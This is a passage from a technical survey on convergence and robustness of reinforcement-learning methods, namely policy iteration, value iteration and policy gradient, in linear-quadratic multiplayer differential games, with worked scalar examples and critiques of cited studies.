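In the scalar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 with costs 9x² + u_i², one round of policy iteration lowers both players' gains from 6 to 3.21. From x = 1, each player's total cost rises from 3.21 to 6.77. Along the new trajectory, each player's own change lowers its cost by 2.72, but the other player's weaker control adds 6.27. If player 1 alone had changed its gain, its cost would have fallen to 2.29, while player 2's would have risen to 5.34.

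The one-player proof still holds if all the players' costs are proportional to one another. The simultaneous update is then the same as that of a single controller operating all the controls, and every value falls. Kamalapurkar et al. and Guo et al. tested their methods on the same nonlinear game, which has proportional costs, so convergence there is not evidence of convergence in other games.

### What equivalence with policy iteration proves

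Exact and sufficiently varied data give the same values and strategies as the model-based equations. Convergence arguments for learning in games often conclude from this equivalence that the learned strategies converge because policy iteration does, but that conclusion requires a separate proof that policy iteration converges in the game at hand.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and claim only a local guarantee for their Q-learning method, the same one they proved for policy iteration. The one-player result does not extend directly to multiplayer games, because one player's update can raise the others' costs and because the coupled Riccati equations may have several stabilising solutions or none.

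Because the learning algorithm is equivalent to policy iteration, it also fails when policy iteration fails. In the scalar game, players who learn from perfect measurements and start with gains of 6 go through the same iterations as policy iteration started from those gains. If the iterations never converge, a rule that stops the algorithm when the values stop changing will never take effect.

### A cycle in the scalar game

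One round of simultaneous policy iteration in the scalar game replaces each gain k_i by

$$k_i^{+} = \frac{9+k_i^2}{2(k_1+k_2-5)} .$$

Starting from gains of 6, both players' gains end up alternating between 3.21 and 6.79. When both gains are high, the state returns quickly, so each player lowers its gain. When both are low, the state returns slowly, so each raises it again. The two values add up to exactly 10. Both stabilise the system, so its behaviour would not reveal that the iterations have failed to converge.

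The cycle requires the players to behave identically. If they differ slightly, the difference grows by a factor of about 1.8 every two rounds. Starting from gains of 6.01 and 5.99, the gap reaches 0.7 after 12 rounds, and after 30 rounds the gains are close to 9 and 1, the equilibrium in which player 1 supplies most of the control. Players that share sensors make identical errors and can stay in the cycle, while players with separate sensors will probably leave it. The measurement errors then determine which player ends up with the larger gain.

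### A local test

Whether an iteration converges near a given equilibrium depends on its derivative there, which gives the effect of a small error in the old gains on the new ones. In the scalar game the derivative is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -p_1/s \\ -p_2/s & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = p_1+p_2-a .$$

The diagonal entries are zero because player i's equilibrium gain minimises its own cost, so a small error in that gain leaves the player's value unchanged to first order. The other entries are negative because a player lowers its gain when its partner's gain rises.

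The spectral radius of D, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is the local rate. If it is below 1, errors near the equilibrium eventually shrink by about that factor in each round. If it is above 1, almost every nearby start moves away. Here the rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{p_1+p_2-a} ,$$

which is 0.6 at (9, 1) and (1, 9), and about 1.30 at the shared equilibrium (4.07, 4.07). The equilibrium that treats the players alike therefore repels the method, and the two lopsided ones attract it.

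When a is positive, the rate at the shared equilibrium is below 1 exactly when q > a², which is also when the game has no other equilibrium. When a² > q, the lopsided equilibria exist and have the rate √q/a, which is below 1. All the rates approach 1 near the threshold a² = q, so convergence there can be very slow.

At the equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player's value is stationary in the opponent's gain as well as its own, because V_2 = −V_1. All the entries of D are therefore zero, and local convergence is as fast as with one player. In a nonzero-sum game, one player's gain can affect another's value to first order, which makes entries of D nonzero and can make the equilibrium repelling.

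Handwerker and colleagues derive the corresponding derivative for linear games with any number of players, with or without noise whose size depends on the state and the controls. They prove that if the derivative's spectral radius at an equilibrium is below 1, policy iteration converges at a linear rate from every starting point close enough to that equilibrium. The test requires knowing the equilibrium and the model, so it is easier to use for explaining a method's behaviour than for assuring a learner that the method will converge.

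### Updating one player at a time

The players can also take turns, each evaluating the current strategies after the previous player has changed its own. Handwerker and colleagues prove that this sequential version never loses stability. If only player i changes strategy, the second integral in the cost equation above disappears, and the old value V_i falls along every new trajectory at least as fast as player i's cost accumulates. Since V_i is positive away from the origin, the state must return to the origin.

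Simultaneous updates can make a stable system unstable. Take three identical players with dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 and costs x² + u_i², each using gain 3.6. The gains add up to 10.8, so the state decays quickly. Each player then lowers its gain to 1.2, which brings the total to 3.6. This is less than 5, so the state grows without limit. If the players update in turn instead, player 1 moves to 1.20, player 2 moves only to 2.05 because the state now decays more slowly, and player 3 raises its gain to 3.76. The total is 7.0, and the system stays stable.

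Taking turns is also faster per round. For two players, Handwerker and colleagues prove that the sequential rate is the square of the simultaneous one. In the scalar game it is 0.36 at the lopsided equilibria and 1.68 at the shared one. The same equilibria therefore attract or repel under both schemes. If the players learn from their current strategies, the faster rate doesn't save data, because a sequential round needs two experiments and makes the same progress as two simultaneous rounds. With an off-policy method, which reuses one record, the sequential scheme needs no additional data.

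Away from an equilibrium, the schemes can lead to different outcomes. Sequential updating does not cycle when it starts from gains of 6. If player 1 updates first, the gains move to (3.21, 5.34), (2.72, 6.13) and (2.13, 7.14) and approach (1, 9). The player that updates first lowers its gain first, and the other has to compensate. But in the initialisation of Vrabie and Lewis, the first player learned while the other did nothing, and the first player ended up with the heavier control load.

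### When the order decides

The local convergence rate of a two-player game does not depend on which player starts each round, because the repeated sequences 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1 differ only in their first step. With three players there are two distinct orders, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, and every other order is one of these with a different starting point.

Handwerker and colleagues give a noise-free example in which this choice determines whether an equilibrium attracts at all. The state obeys dx/dt = u_1 + u_2 + u_3, and each player pays 0.5x² plus its own squared control. In addition, player 1 pays 4.5u_3², player 2 pays 4.5u_1² and player 3 pays 4.5u_2². Gains of 1 for everyone form an equilibrium, with these local rates:

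| Update rule | Factor on the error per round |
|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3 | 0.30 |
| Order 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 |
| All at once | 1.36 |
| All at once, each moving half the way | 0.92 |

In the order that converges, every player updates immediately after the player whose control effort appears in its cost function, so it uses current information about the largest cost that another player imposes on it. A designer who knows the cost functions could look for such an order, but a general game may not have one.

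The last row shows a common remedy, in which each player moves only part of the way from its old gain to the improved one. This works when the error changes sign or rotates from round to round, because averaging with the old gain cancels part of the overshoot. It cannot help when the error grows in a constant direction. At the shared equilibrium of the scalar game, the eigenvalues of D are −1.30 and +1.30. Half steps change them to −0.15 and 1.15, so the cycle disappears, but any difference between the players' gains still grows.

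Noise can make the order in which players update matter more. In a three-player example with two state variables, Handwerker and colleagues multiplied the noise by a factor s and followed one equilibrium. Without noise, all schemes had rates below 0.08. Simultaneous updating stopped converging locally at about s = 4.6. The order 1, 2, 3 was the fastest without noise but stopped converging locally at about s = 5.7, while the order 2, 1, 3 converged over the whole range tested. At s = 6, the order 2, 1, 3 reached the equilibrium to machine precision in about 30 rounds, whereas after 33 rounds simultaneous updating had arrived at strategies that did not stabilise the system. The game was constructed to make these effects visible, so it does not show how common they are.

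### Exact best responses are no safer

Policy iteration improves each player's strategy by one step at a time. In iterated best response, each player instead computes the exact optimum against the others' current strategies. Handwerker, Günther and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coupled-Improvement Policy Iteration in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* that this extra computation does not improve convergence near an equilibrium. A player's value there does not change to first order when its own gain changes slightly, so iterated best response has the same derivative as simultaneous one-step improvement, with or without noise.

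Farther from the equilibrium, computing the exact best response can do more harm than taking a single improvement step. In the scalar game, the best response to a partner with gain 6 is a gain of 2.16, compared with 3.21 after a single improvement step. If both players respond exactly, each optimizes against a gain that the other is replacing at the same time. Their new gains add up to 4.32, and the system is unstable after one round.

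When the controls create noise, updating each player against the others' fixed strategies also leaves out how one player's noise affects another's best control. Handwerker and colleagues therefore solve the players' improvement equations jointly, as Wang and colleagues do, and call this coupled improvement. Without noise from the controls, coupled improvement reduces to the ordinary simultaneous update, so it does not remove the repelling equilibrium or the cycle in the scalar game.

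When noise is strong, coupled improvement succeeds far more often than iterated best response. Handwerker and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games with ten state variables and two controls per player, and raised the noise in six steps towards the level at which no linear strategy can stabilise the system. The share of runs in which iterated best response succeeded fell from 80% to below 1%, while coupled improvement succeeded in at least 98.9% of runs at every level. These shares include only the runs in which at least one method found an equilibrium, between 684 and 974 per level, so they overstate how often either method solves a random game. Between 94% and 99.5% of the failures of iterated best response occurred at equilibria that repel it, so more iterations would not have helped.

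Near the stability limit, the same slow, noisy motion of the system dominates every player's cost. The players' value matrices become almost proportional, and every player's main aim is to keep the system stable. This agreement speeds up coupled improvement, whose local rate tends to zero. The rate of iterated best response instead tends to a limit that depends on how much the players' noise overlaps. With three players who each have one control, iterated best response diverges locally if every pair of noise directions is less than 60° apart in a suitable measure. With two players the limit stays below 1, and iterated best response was locally convergent at all 5,785 equilibria found in 1,000 such games.

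### The same coupling in discrete time

In discrete time, the players' improvement equations are coupled even without noise, because the next state depends on all the players' controls. Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024) solve these equations jointly in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* and compare the result with two policy-gradient methods, which change each player's gain in the direction that lowers that player's cost. The natural policy gradient corrects this direction for how often the system visits each state. The Gauss-Newton method also divides by the curvature of the cost. With a step size of one half, it gives each player's improvement step with the other players' gains held at their old values.

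For each number of players, the tests used 1,000 random games with four state variables. All the systems were stable without control, and every method started from zero gains. Value iteration computed the target equilibrium.

| Method | Two players: runs that converged | Average iterations | Four players: runs that converged | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration, joint update | 960 | 7 | 945 | 7 |
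| Gauss-Newton gradient | 880 | 161 | 8 | 1,259 |
| Natural policy gradient | 5 | 139 | 0 | – |

Adding players barely affects the convergence of the joint update, while the update against old gains almost always fails with four players. Guan and colleagues suspect that the players overshoot when they ignore one another's simultaneous changes, as they do in the three-player example above. The result for the natural gradient is weaker evidence because it used a fixed step size of 0.1 for all games. The study compares policy iteration with value iteration only by the equilibrium they reach. Most policy iteration runs reached the same equilibrium as value iteration, but the study gives no figures for the speed of value iteration. A run that ended at a different equilibrium would not count as converged.

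The advantage of the joint update depends on the time step. In a sampled version of the scalar game, the term coupling the players' improvement equations becomes negligible relative to the control cost as the step shrinks. The two updates coincide in the continuous-time limit, so these success rates do not apply to differential games without noise.

### A certificate at the starting point

The derivative test requires knowing the equilibrium. Wang and colleagues replace it with a test around the initial gains K⁽⁰⁾, for linear games with noise and jumps. Consider all the gains within a distance δ of K⁽⁰⁾. The test requires that

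- every set of gains in this ball stabilises the system;
- the joint improvement equations have a unique solution throughout the ball;
- the derivative of the iteration has a norm of at most q < 1 throughout the ball, where the norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an error in one round;
- the first update moves the gains by a distance η of at most (1 − q)δ.

The iterates then stay in the ball, because the first step is short and each later step is at most q times as long as the one before. They converge to the only equilibrium in the ball, their distance from it after l rounds is at most q^l η/(1 − q), and every strategy along the way stabilises the system. The result also proves that this equilibrium exists. The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem, and the paper gives explicit bounds for checking each condition.

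In the simulated game of Wang and colleagues, both algorithms converged from zero gains, although the norm of the derivative there is 4.99, which fails the test. When they checked the record afterwards, the test passed from the third update onwards, on balls with radii of 0.06 and 0.09, so it did not cover the risky early updates.

The scalar game with a = −1 and q = 5, which has one equilibrium at gains of 1, shows the same effect and can be worked by hand. Starting from zero, the gains go to 2.5, 0.94, 1.02 and 0.99. At zero the norm of the derivative is 5, so the test fails. After the third update, when the gains are 1.02, the norm stays below 0.4 on a ball of radius 0.1 and the next step is 0.04 long, so the test passes.

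The test can also reject starting gains from which the iteration converges, because of how it measures distance. At the equilibrium (9, 1) of the game with a = 5, an error in player 2's gain changes player 1's next gain by 1.8 times as much, and an error in player 1's gain changes player 2's by 0.2 times as much. The norm in the explicit test is therefore 1.8, so the test fails even for players who start at the equilibrium, although the errors shrink by a factor of 0.36 every two rounds. Measuring player 1's error in units three times as large lowers the norm to 0.6, so the equilibrium passes. The general theorem allows this rescaling, but the players have to find the right scale.

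The bounds depend on the full model, including the drift matrix. A player who knows only part of the dynamics cannot compute them from the quantities the learning algorithm estimates, and would first have to identify the system. The guarantee also assumes exact averages over the random noise.

### Value iteration and the shared equilibrium

Continuous value iteration adjusts the estimates p_i along their Riccati residuals. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9,

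$$\frac{dp_i}{ds} = 9+10p_i-p_i^2-2p_1p_2 .$$

From p_1 = p_2 = 0, both estimates rise smoothly to 4.07, the equilibrium that repels policy iteration. This convergence is fragile because the difference between the estimates grows at the rate 10 − p_1 − p_2, found by subtracting one equation from the other, and this rate is 1.86 at the shared equilibrium. Starting from p_1 = 0.01 and p_2 = 0, the estimates are about 4.10 and 4.01 at s = 0.5, then drift apart and are close to 9 and 1 by s = 5.

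This behaviour is harder to detect than a cycle. A learner that stops when its estimates change slowly may stop near 4.07 and report convergence. With a stricter threshold, it would have continued to a very different division of the work. Small steps do not help, because the difference grows in a constant direction.

### Policy gradient can avoid an equilibrium

Policy gradient does not require computing a value function for every state or solving an improvement equation, and it is the standard method for large neural networks. In a linear game with one player, it converges to the optimum. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that with several players it may not converge even when started very close to an equilibrium. In their discrete-time games, all players simultaneously take small gradient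 steps to lower their own costs.

If the initial states vary in every direction, the gradients of all the players vanish only at a Nash equilibrium, so the gradient method cannot settle at any other point. But an equilibrium can be a saddle point of the gradient dynamics, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. The nearby starting points that lead to it then form a set of measure zero, so players who choose their initial gains at random in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium will miss it with probability one, however small their steps.

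The shared equilibrium of the scalar game is a continuous-time example of such a saddle point. The slope of player i's cost from x = 1 with respect to its own gain is (k_i − p_i)/s, where p_i is the value coefficient of the current strategies and s = k_1 + k_2 − 5. A gradient step therefore moves the gain a small part of the way towards the policy iteration update. Gains that start equal converge to 4.07 without cycling, while gains that start unequal move away towards (9, 1) or (1, 9).

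Mazumdar and colleagues also observed players who reached no equilibrium and settled into limit cycles, which is a worse failure than leaving one equilibrium for another. The time averages of these cycles were not equilibria either. They found it easy to generate two-player games that satisfy the saddle condition, and concluded that such games are common. But the proportion in random samples depends on how one draws the matrices, and an engineered system does not resemble a random draw.

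Policy gradient methods have been shown to converge globally in some other settings. Mazumdar and colleagues cite such results for projected policy gradient in two-player zero-sum linear games. Guan and colleagues cite a proof that the natural policy gradient converges globally in nonzero-sum games if the horizon is finite, the system is noisy enough and the step size is suitable. Neither setting matches the infinite-horizon, noise-free games that most integral reinforcement learning papers study.

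### What carries over to nonlinear games

All the convergence results in this section are for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Wang and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work, but some of the arguments apply more widely.

The equation for the change in a player's cost also holds for nonlinear dynamics, as long as the value functions are differentiable. Sequential updates preserve stability for the same reason as in linear games, because if player i alone improves its strategy, its old value function decreases along the new trajectories. Stability is guaranteed only in the region where the value function is known, and only if the evaluation is exact. In a nonlinear game, the other players' costs may still become infinite, because the state may approach equilibrium too slowly.

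The failures in linear games carry over to nonlinear games through the behaviour near the origin. Suppose the strategies and value functions are smooth and the closed-loop system's linear part is stable. The quadratic part of each value function then depends only on the linear parts of the dynamics and strategies, and the improved strategy's linear part depends only on that quadratic part. The linear parts of the strategies therefore change as they would under policy iteration on the linearised game, whatever the higher-order terms are. An example is the game dx/dt = 5x − x³ + u_1 + u_2 with the same costs as before. If both players start with u_i = −6x, the slopes of their strategies at the origin end up alternating between −3.21 and −6.79, as in the linear game.

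Checking the linearised game takes little computation and can warn a designer that the nonlinear iteration may not reach a given equilibrium. If an equilibrium of the linearised game repels policy iteration, almost no smooth initial strategies will lead the nonlinear iteration to the corresponding nonlinear equilibrium. Convergence of the linearised iteration determines the behaviour only near the origin. Farther out, the strategies may fail to converge or to stabilise the system.

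Even in a linear game, policy iteration can converge to a nonlinear equilibrium if the initial strategies are nonlinear. The state of the scalar game never crosses zero, so the strategies on the positive and negative sides do not affect each other. If player 1 starts with a slightly larger gain than player 2 for x > 0 and a slightly smaller one for x < 0, policy iteration leads to (9, 1) on the positive side and (1, 9) on the negative side. The value functions of this equilibrium are not quadratic, so players who use only the basis function x² can't represent them. They would fit one coefficient to data from both sides, and the answer would depend on which side they sampled more.

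## Robustness to disturbances and learning errors

Robustness covers both how well the learned strategies handle disturbances and how well the learning handles its own errors. Players may learn on an undisturbed system and later face gusts, load changes or worn parts. During learning, sensor noise, sampled integrals and imperfect basis functions distort every evaluation, and the next round builds on the result. A method can be robust to learning errors but not to disturbances. For example, policy iteration for one player tolerates small errors in its steps, but the strategy it finds is not designed for disturbances unless the designer includes them in the cost.

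### The disturbance as an opponent

Engineers call worst-case design, with its imaginary opponent, H-infinity control. Take the one-player system dx/dt = x + u + d with running cost x² + u² − γ²d². If u is the equilibrium strategy of this zero-sum game, then a system that starts at rest satisfies

$$\int_0^\infty (x^2+u^2)\,dt \;\le\; \gamma^2\int_0^\infty d^2\,dt$$

for every disturbance d with finite energy. The number γ is the attenuation level, and a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. With V = px², the equation for the game is 1 + 2p − (1 − 1/γ²)p² = 0. When γ is infinite, disturbances play no part and the gain is the familiar 2.41. For γ = 2 it rises to 3.10, and as γ approaches 1 it grows without limit. Protection has a price: without disturbances, the gain of 3.10 costs 4.6% more than the optimum.

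The attenuation level also measures tolerance to model error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) analyses this tolerance with the small-gain theorem. A modelling error acts as feedback that turns the state and control into a disturbance. The closed loop remains stable if the error's amplification is at most 1/γ and the controlled system amplifies disturbances by less than γ. In the example, the system with a gain of 2.41 amplifies disturbances by at most 1.85, so it tolerates any error with amplification below 0.54. A gain of 3.10 raises that limit to 0.64. These limits are cautious because they cover every kind of error. If only the drift coefficient is wrong, the two gains tolerate increases of 1.41 and 2.10 in that coefficient.

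An, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-player H∞ Differential Game using On-Policy and Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, combine this idea with a nonzero-sum game. The system is linear, and every player i has its own disturbance d_i, which tries to raise player i's cost:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Ax + \sum_{j=1}^N B_ju_j + \sum_{j=1}^N C_jd_j, \qquad r_i = x^TQ_ix + \sum_{j=1}^N u_j^TR_{ij}u_j - \gamma^2\sum_{j=1}^N\|d_j\|^2 .$$

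Each player's equilibrium strategy has the same form as in a game without disturbances, and d_i = C_iᵀ∇V_i/(2γ²). Inserting them into the Bellman equation gives one Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation per player,

$$0 = r_i(x,u^*,d^*) + \nabla V_i^T\Bigl(Ax+\sum_{j=1}^N B_ju_j^*+\sum_{j=1}^N C_jd_j^*\Bigr).$$

The equilibrium protects player i less fully than in a zero-sum game. It guarantees that d_i alone cannot raise player i's cost while every other disturbance d_j follows its own equilibrium strategy, which is chosen to raise player j's cost. The equilibrium inequality does not bound the effect of a disturbance that acts through several channels at once, in the combination worst for player i, unless the players' value functions agree. The stability proof also has a gap, because it treats the running cost r_i as nonnegative at every moment, whereas the attenuation condition concerns only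 total costs from rest.

An and colleagues give two learning algorithms. The on-policy one needs B_i and C_i but not A. It requires the disturbances to switch to new strategies in every round, which is possible in simulation but not with a real disturbance such as wind. They call it policy iteration, but the printed update uses the previous weights at the end of each interval, as value iteration does. The off-policy algorithm keeps the behaviour of players and disturbances fixed and needs none of the matrices, but the players must measure the applied disturbances because these appear in its equation. It also assumes that all players share the same B and all disturbances share the same C.

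The simulation has three players, two state variables and γ = 5. Both algorithms reached the same value weights, which satisfied the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equations. The test of robustness was mild because B and C are equal in this example, so the worst disturbance only cancels a fraction R_ii/γ² of each player's control (8%, 12% and 20%). The published plots show the state returning to zero under the learned strategies, but they do not include tests against other disturbances.

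### Following a moving target

A reference signal is another outside influence on the players. Jing and colleagues study N players who must make the state x of a nonlinear system with unknown drift follow a signal r, which obeys its own differential equation. They combine the tracking error e = x − r and r into one larger state and apply off-policy integral learning to it, assuming known input dynamics and using one critic per player. They discount future costs to keep the totals finite.

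They conclude that the tracking error converges to zero at the Nash equilibrium. That does not hold in general, because a player whose cost includes control effort will accept some error to reduce that effort. For example, with dx/dt = x + u, a constant target of 1, running cost (x − 1)² + u² and a discount rate of 0.1, holding the state at 1 requires a constant u = −1. The optimal strategy lets the state settle at 1/1.9, or about 0.53. Their convergence argument also relies on the earlier claim that policy iteration converges in nonzero-sum games, which the scalar game contradicts.

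The simulation uses two players with different trade-offs between error and effort, 100 samples taken 0.05 seconds apart, and a sinusoidal probing signal. The state followed the reference after about 20 seconds, against 90 seconds for an earlier method. The reference moves on a circle of radius 0.3, while the initial error is about 2.1, so a small lasting error would be hard to see in the plots. The learned value functions can't be right, because the printed weights give player 1 a value of about −0.6 at the starting point, although its cost is never negative. These values therefore can't support the claim by Jing and colleagues that their lower values show better control than the earlier method. The strategies may still track well, because they depend on only some of the weights. Jing and colleagues report no test with sensor noise or disturbances.

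### When every evaluation contains an error

Suppose that in round k the learner obtains the right value matrix plus an error Δ_k. The useful property here comes from control theory, where a system is input-to-state stable if bounded inputs have bounded effects that shrink with the inputs. Treat the rounds of learning as the system and the errors as its input. Learning is small-disturbance input-to-state stable if, from any stabilising start, all errors below some threshold give

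$$\|P_k-P^*\| \;\le\; \kappa\bigl(\|P_0-P^*\|,\,k\bigr) + \rho\Bigl(\sup_i\|\Delta_i\|\Bigr).$$

The function κ falls to zero as k grows, so the effect of the starting point fades. The function ρ is zero when there are no errors and increases with their size. The threshold may depend on the starting point.

Pang, Bian and Jiang (2022), in *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, proved that policy iteration for one player on a linear system has this property. It is stronger than local input-to-state stability, which covers only starts near the optimum, and weaker than the global version, which allows errors of any size. They used it to show that an off-policy learner tolerates small, bounded, unknown disturbances to the dynamics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a local result for discrete time and applies it to off-policy least-squares policy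 iteration.

Cui and Jiang (2023), in *A Lyapunov characterization of robust policy optimization*, found explicit bounds. They measure progress by W_k = tr(P_k) − tr(P*), the average excess cost over random starting states. In discrete time, an error of size δ_k in the new gain leads to

$$W_{k+1} \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\frac1a\Bigr)W_k + b\,\delta_k^2 ,$$

where a depends on how slowly the optimal closed-loop system settles, and b on the costs, the input matrix and the start. The excess cost therefore ends up proportional to the square of the largest error. The same argument covers several sources of error, including an inaccurate model, noisy data, rounding and wrong estimates of the cost matrices.

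In the one-player example dx/dt = x + u, the excess cost grows with the square of small evaluation errors, and only errors above a threshold can destabilise the system. If every evaluation returns a value 0.1 too high, the gain settles at about 2.52 instead of 2.41, but the true cost exceeds the optimum by only 0.0035. Any gain above 1 stabilises the system, and an exact evaluation never returns less than the optimum of 2.41, so errors smaller than 1.41 cannot make the system unstable, although a single larger error near the optimum can.

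Value iteration has its own version. Bian and Jiang add a disturbance to the Riccati flow,

$$\frac{dP}{ds} = \mathcal R(P) + \Delta(s),$$

where it acts like a change in the state cost Q. Bian and Jiang prove that P stays bounded if Q + Δ(s) remains positive semidefinite and bounded, and that P converges to the optimum if Δ(s) also fades to zero. If Δ stays constant, P heads for the optimum of the altered cost. With Δ = 0.1, the example ends at 2.449 instead of 2.414. A further part of the theorem lets Δ be the output of another learning process that reacts to P. This part leads to their convergence condition for games, in which each player's estimates disturb the other's, and explains why that condition requires weak coupling.

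### Two loops for a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, the one-player argument still applies if the controller learns in two loops, as Cui, Başar and Jiang do for discrete-time linear systems. The inner loop holds the controller's strategy fixed and learns the adversary's most damaging response. The outer loop then improves the controller against that response. It minimises a single function, the worst-case cost, so each exact step lowers that cost.

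In practice the inner loop has to stop early, so the outer loop works with a slightly wrong adversary. The method would be impractical if the inner loop needed more and more steps as the outer loop advanced, but Cui and colleagues prove that a fixed number is enough for a given accuracy throughout. They also prove that both loops are small-disturbance input-to-state stable, so small learning errors leave the controller near the optimal one. The controller also tolerates a mismatch of size 1/γ. They give an off-policy version for systems with Gaussian noise that the learner cannot measure, and test it in simulation on a cart that balances a pole.

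*Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (Wang, 2026) also uses nested loops, in continuous time and with noise that depends on the state and both players' controls. One version of the algorithm requires partial knowledge of the model, and another requires none. The convergence proof requires the sampled data to satisfy rank conditions, and the regressions again need averages over many runs.

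### What survives in a nonzero-sum game

The one-player proof depends on the excess cost over a unique optimum falling in every exact round. A nonzero-sum game with several equilibria has no single optimum from which to measure this excess. Even the sum of the players' costs can rise, as it does in the scalar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2 in the first exact round from gains of 6.

Near an equilibrium that passes the local convergence test of Handwerker and colleagues, errors have a bounded effect. If each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most q < 1 in a suitable norm and adds an error of at most ε, the iterates end up within ε/(1 − q) of the equilibrium. The errors must be small enough to keep the iterates in the region where this contraction holds.

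At the equilibrium (9, 1) of the scalar game, the derivative of simultaneous policy iteration gives the actual shift. Suppose both evaluations are always 0.1 too high. The deviations δ_1 and δ_2 of the gains then settle where

$$\delta_1 = -1.8\,\delta_2 + 0.1, \qquad \delta_2 = -0.2\,\delta_1 + 0.1 ,$$

which gives δ_1 = −0.125 and δ_2 = +0.125. Player 1 overestimates its value and still ends up with a lower gain, because it responds to player 2's higher one. The gains still add up to 10, so the state decays as fast as before. Player 1's cost falls from 9 to 8.78 and player 2's rises from 1 to 1.03. A learning error can therefore benefit one player at another's expense, whereas a single player at its optimum can only lose.

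The new gains also form an ε-equilibrium with ε ≈ 0.001, meaning that neither player could lower its cost by more than ε by deviating alone.

Errors with opposite signs do more harm. If player 1's evaluations are 0.1 too high and player 2's are 0.1 too low, the gains shift by about +0.44 and −0.19. To first order, no sequence of errors up to 0.1 can cause larger shifts. An error of 0.1 is about 1% of player 1's value and 10% of player 2's.

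No such bound holds at the symmetric equilibrium (4.07, 4.07). With equal errors of 0.1, the same calculation gives an equilibrium with both gains 0.04 higher, but the iteration does not stay near it. Every round multiplies a deviation by about 1.3, so a deviation of one millionth grows to 0.1 in about 45 rounds, and more accurate sensors only delay this growth.

### Equilibria from limited data

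Even noise-free data may not be enough to determine an infinite-horizon equilibrium. *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* considers players who have recorded inputs and outputs but know neither the system matrices nor the state. If the record is rich enough, which requires more data as T grows, every possible trajectory of length T is a linear combination of recorded segments. The players can then solve a T-stage game exactly and find the same equilibria as if they knew the system.

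For an infinite-horizon game, each player solves the T-stage game, applies the first move, and repeats this at every stage. As the shortest horizon among the players grows, each player's cost converges to its cost at the infinite-horizon equilibrium that is the limit of the finite-horizon equilibria. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, that the system is controllable and that certain matrices built from the data are invertible. In a two-player simulation with three state variables, 500 noise-free recorded steps were enough for horizons of up to 100 stages, and a horizon of 20 gave costs close to the limit.

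The continuous-time scalar game shows how a short horizon can fail. The table gives the gains when both players look a fixed time ahead, with no cost beyond that horizon. It also gives each player's cost from x = 1 if both use these gains forever.

| Horizon | Gain of each player | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 2.94 | 10.09 |
| 0.3 | 3.74 | 4.63 |
| 0.5 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
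| Unlimited | 4.07 | 4.07 |

When the horizon is below about 0.17, the players do too little to stabilise the system, because most of the damage occurs after the horizon ends. As the horizon grows, the solution approaches the symmetric equilibrium, but slightly unequal value estimates drift away from it, as in value iteration. Two players with separate noisy records could then each compute an equilibrium in which the other stabilises the system. The 2025 theorem rules this out by assuming exact data, and the paper leaves noisy data, nonlinear dynamics and unknown costs as open problems.

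For linear zero-sum games, *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (Wu, Zhu and Su, 2026) separates the data needed to learn the strategies from the data needed to learn the value function. The change in value over an interval depends only on the states at its endpoints. If the system starts and ends an interval at the origin, this change is zero whatever the value function is, so the off-policy equation has only the gains as unknowns. More generally, the learner can weight the recorded intervals so that the endpoint terms cancel.

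The data determine the new gains if and only if the remaining regression matrix has full column rank. This rank is the same for every stabilising strategy, so checking the recorded data once is enough for all later rounds. The off-policy method for games with jumps instead relies on the assumption that its data stay informative in every round.

Their simulation of frequency control in a power system has three state variables, γ = 5, and six unknowns each for the gains and the value matrix. They compared three records:

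| Record | Rank for the gains | Rank for the value matrix | Error in the control gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs probed for 8 seconds | 6 | 6 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One transition, then twelve loops through the origin | 6 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| No probing | 0 | 6 | no unique answer |

The second record determines the strategy but not the value function. With 50 state variables, Wu and colleagues reduce each regression from 1,375 unknowns to 100 and its working memory from 15.5 to 0.15 megabytes, though both methods used the same 1,475 intervals.

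Full rank guarantees a unique solution from exact data, but the regression can still greatly magnify sensor errors if the matrix is close to losing rank. The method also needs a stabilising initial policy and measurements of the disturbance, which must vary independently of the control. On a real power grid, sudden changes in demand are hard to measure and cannot be scheduled.

### Noise, change and absent players

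Tests with noisy data are more common for one-player problems and zero-sum games than for nonzero-sum games. Cui and Jiang prove that their one-player learning method tolerates sensor noise and unknown disturbances, and they support this with simulations. An and colleagues report no runs with noisy sensors in their three-player simulation, nor do Jing and colleagues in their tracking study.

The dynamics can fluctuate randomly or change permanently. Handwerker and colleagues model uncertain parameters as random fluctuations of the drift and input matrices around known averages, and their equilibria account for these fluctuations. A permanent change can destabilize the system if it is large enough. In the scalar game, the gains (9, 1) keep the system stable until the drift coefficient rises from 5 to 10, while the symmetric gains fail at 8.14. A learner that evaluates its current strategies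 on fresh data will detect a smaller change at the next evaluation. An off-policy learner that reuses one old record will miss the change, and a learner that mixes old and new data will fit a system that matches neither the old dynamics nor the new.

None of these nonzero-sum studies reports a run in which one player drops out or stops updating. In the scalar game at (9, 1), the system stays stable if player 2 drops out but not if player 1 does. At the symmetric equilibrium, losing either player makes the system unstable unless the remaining player raises its gain above 5.

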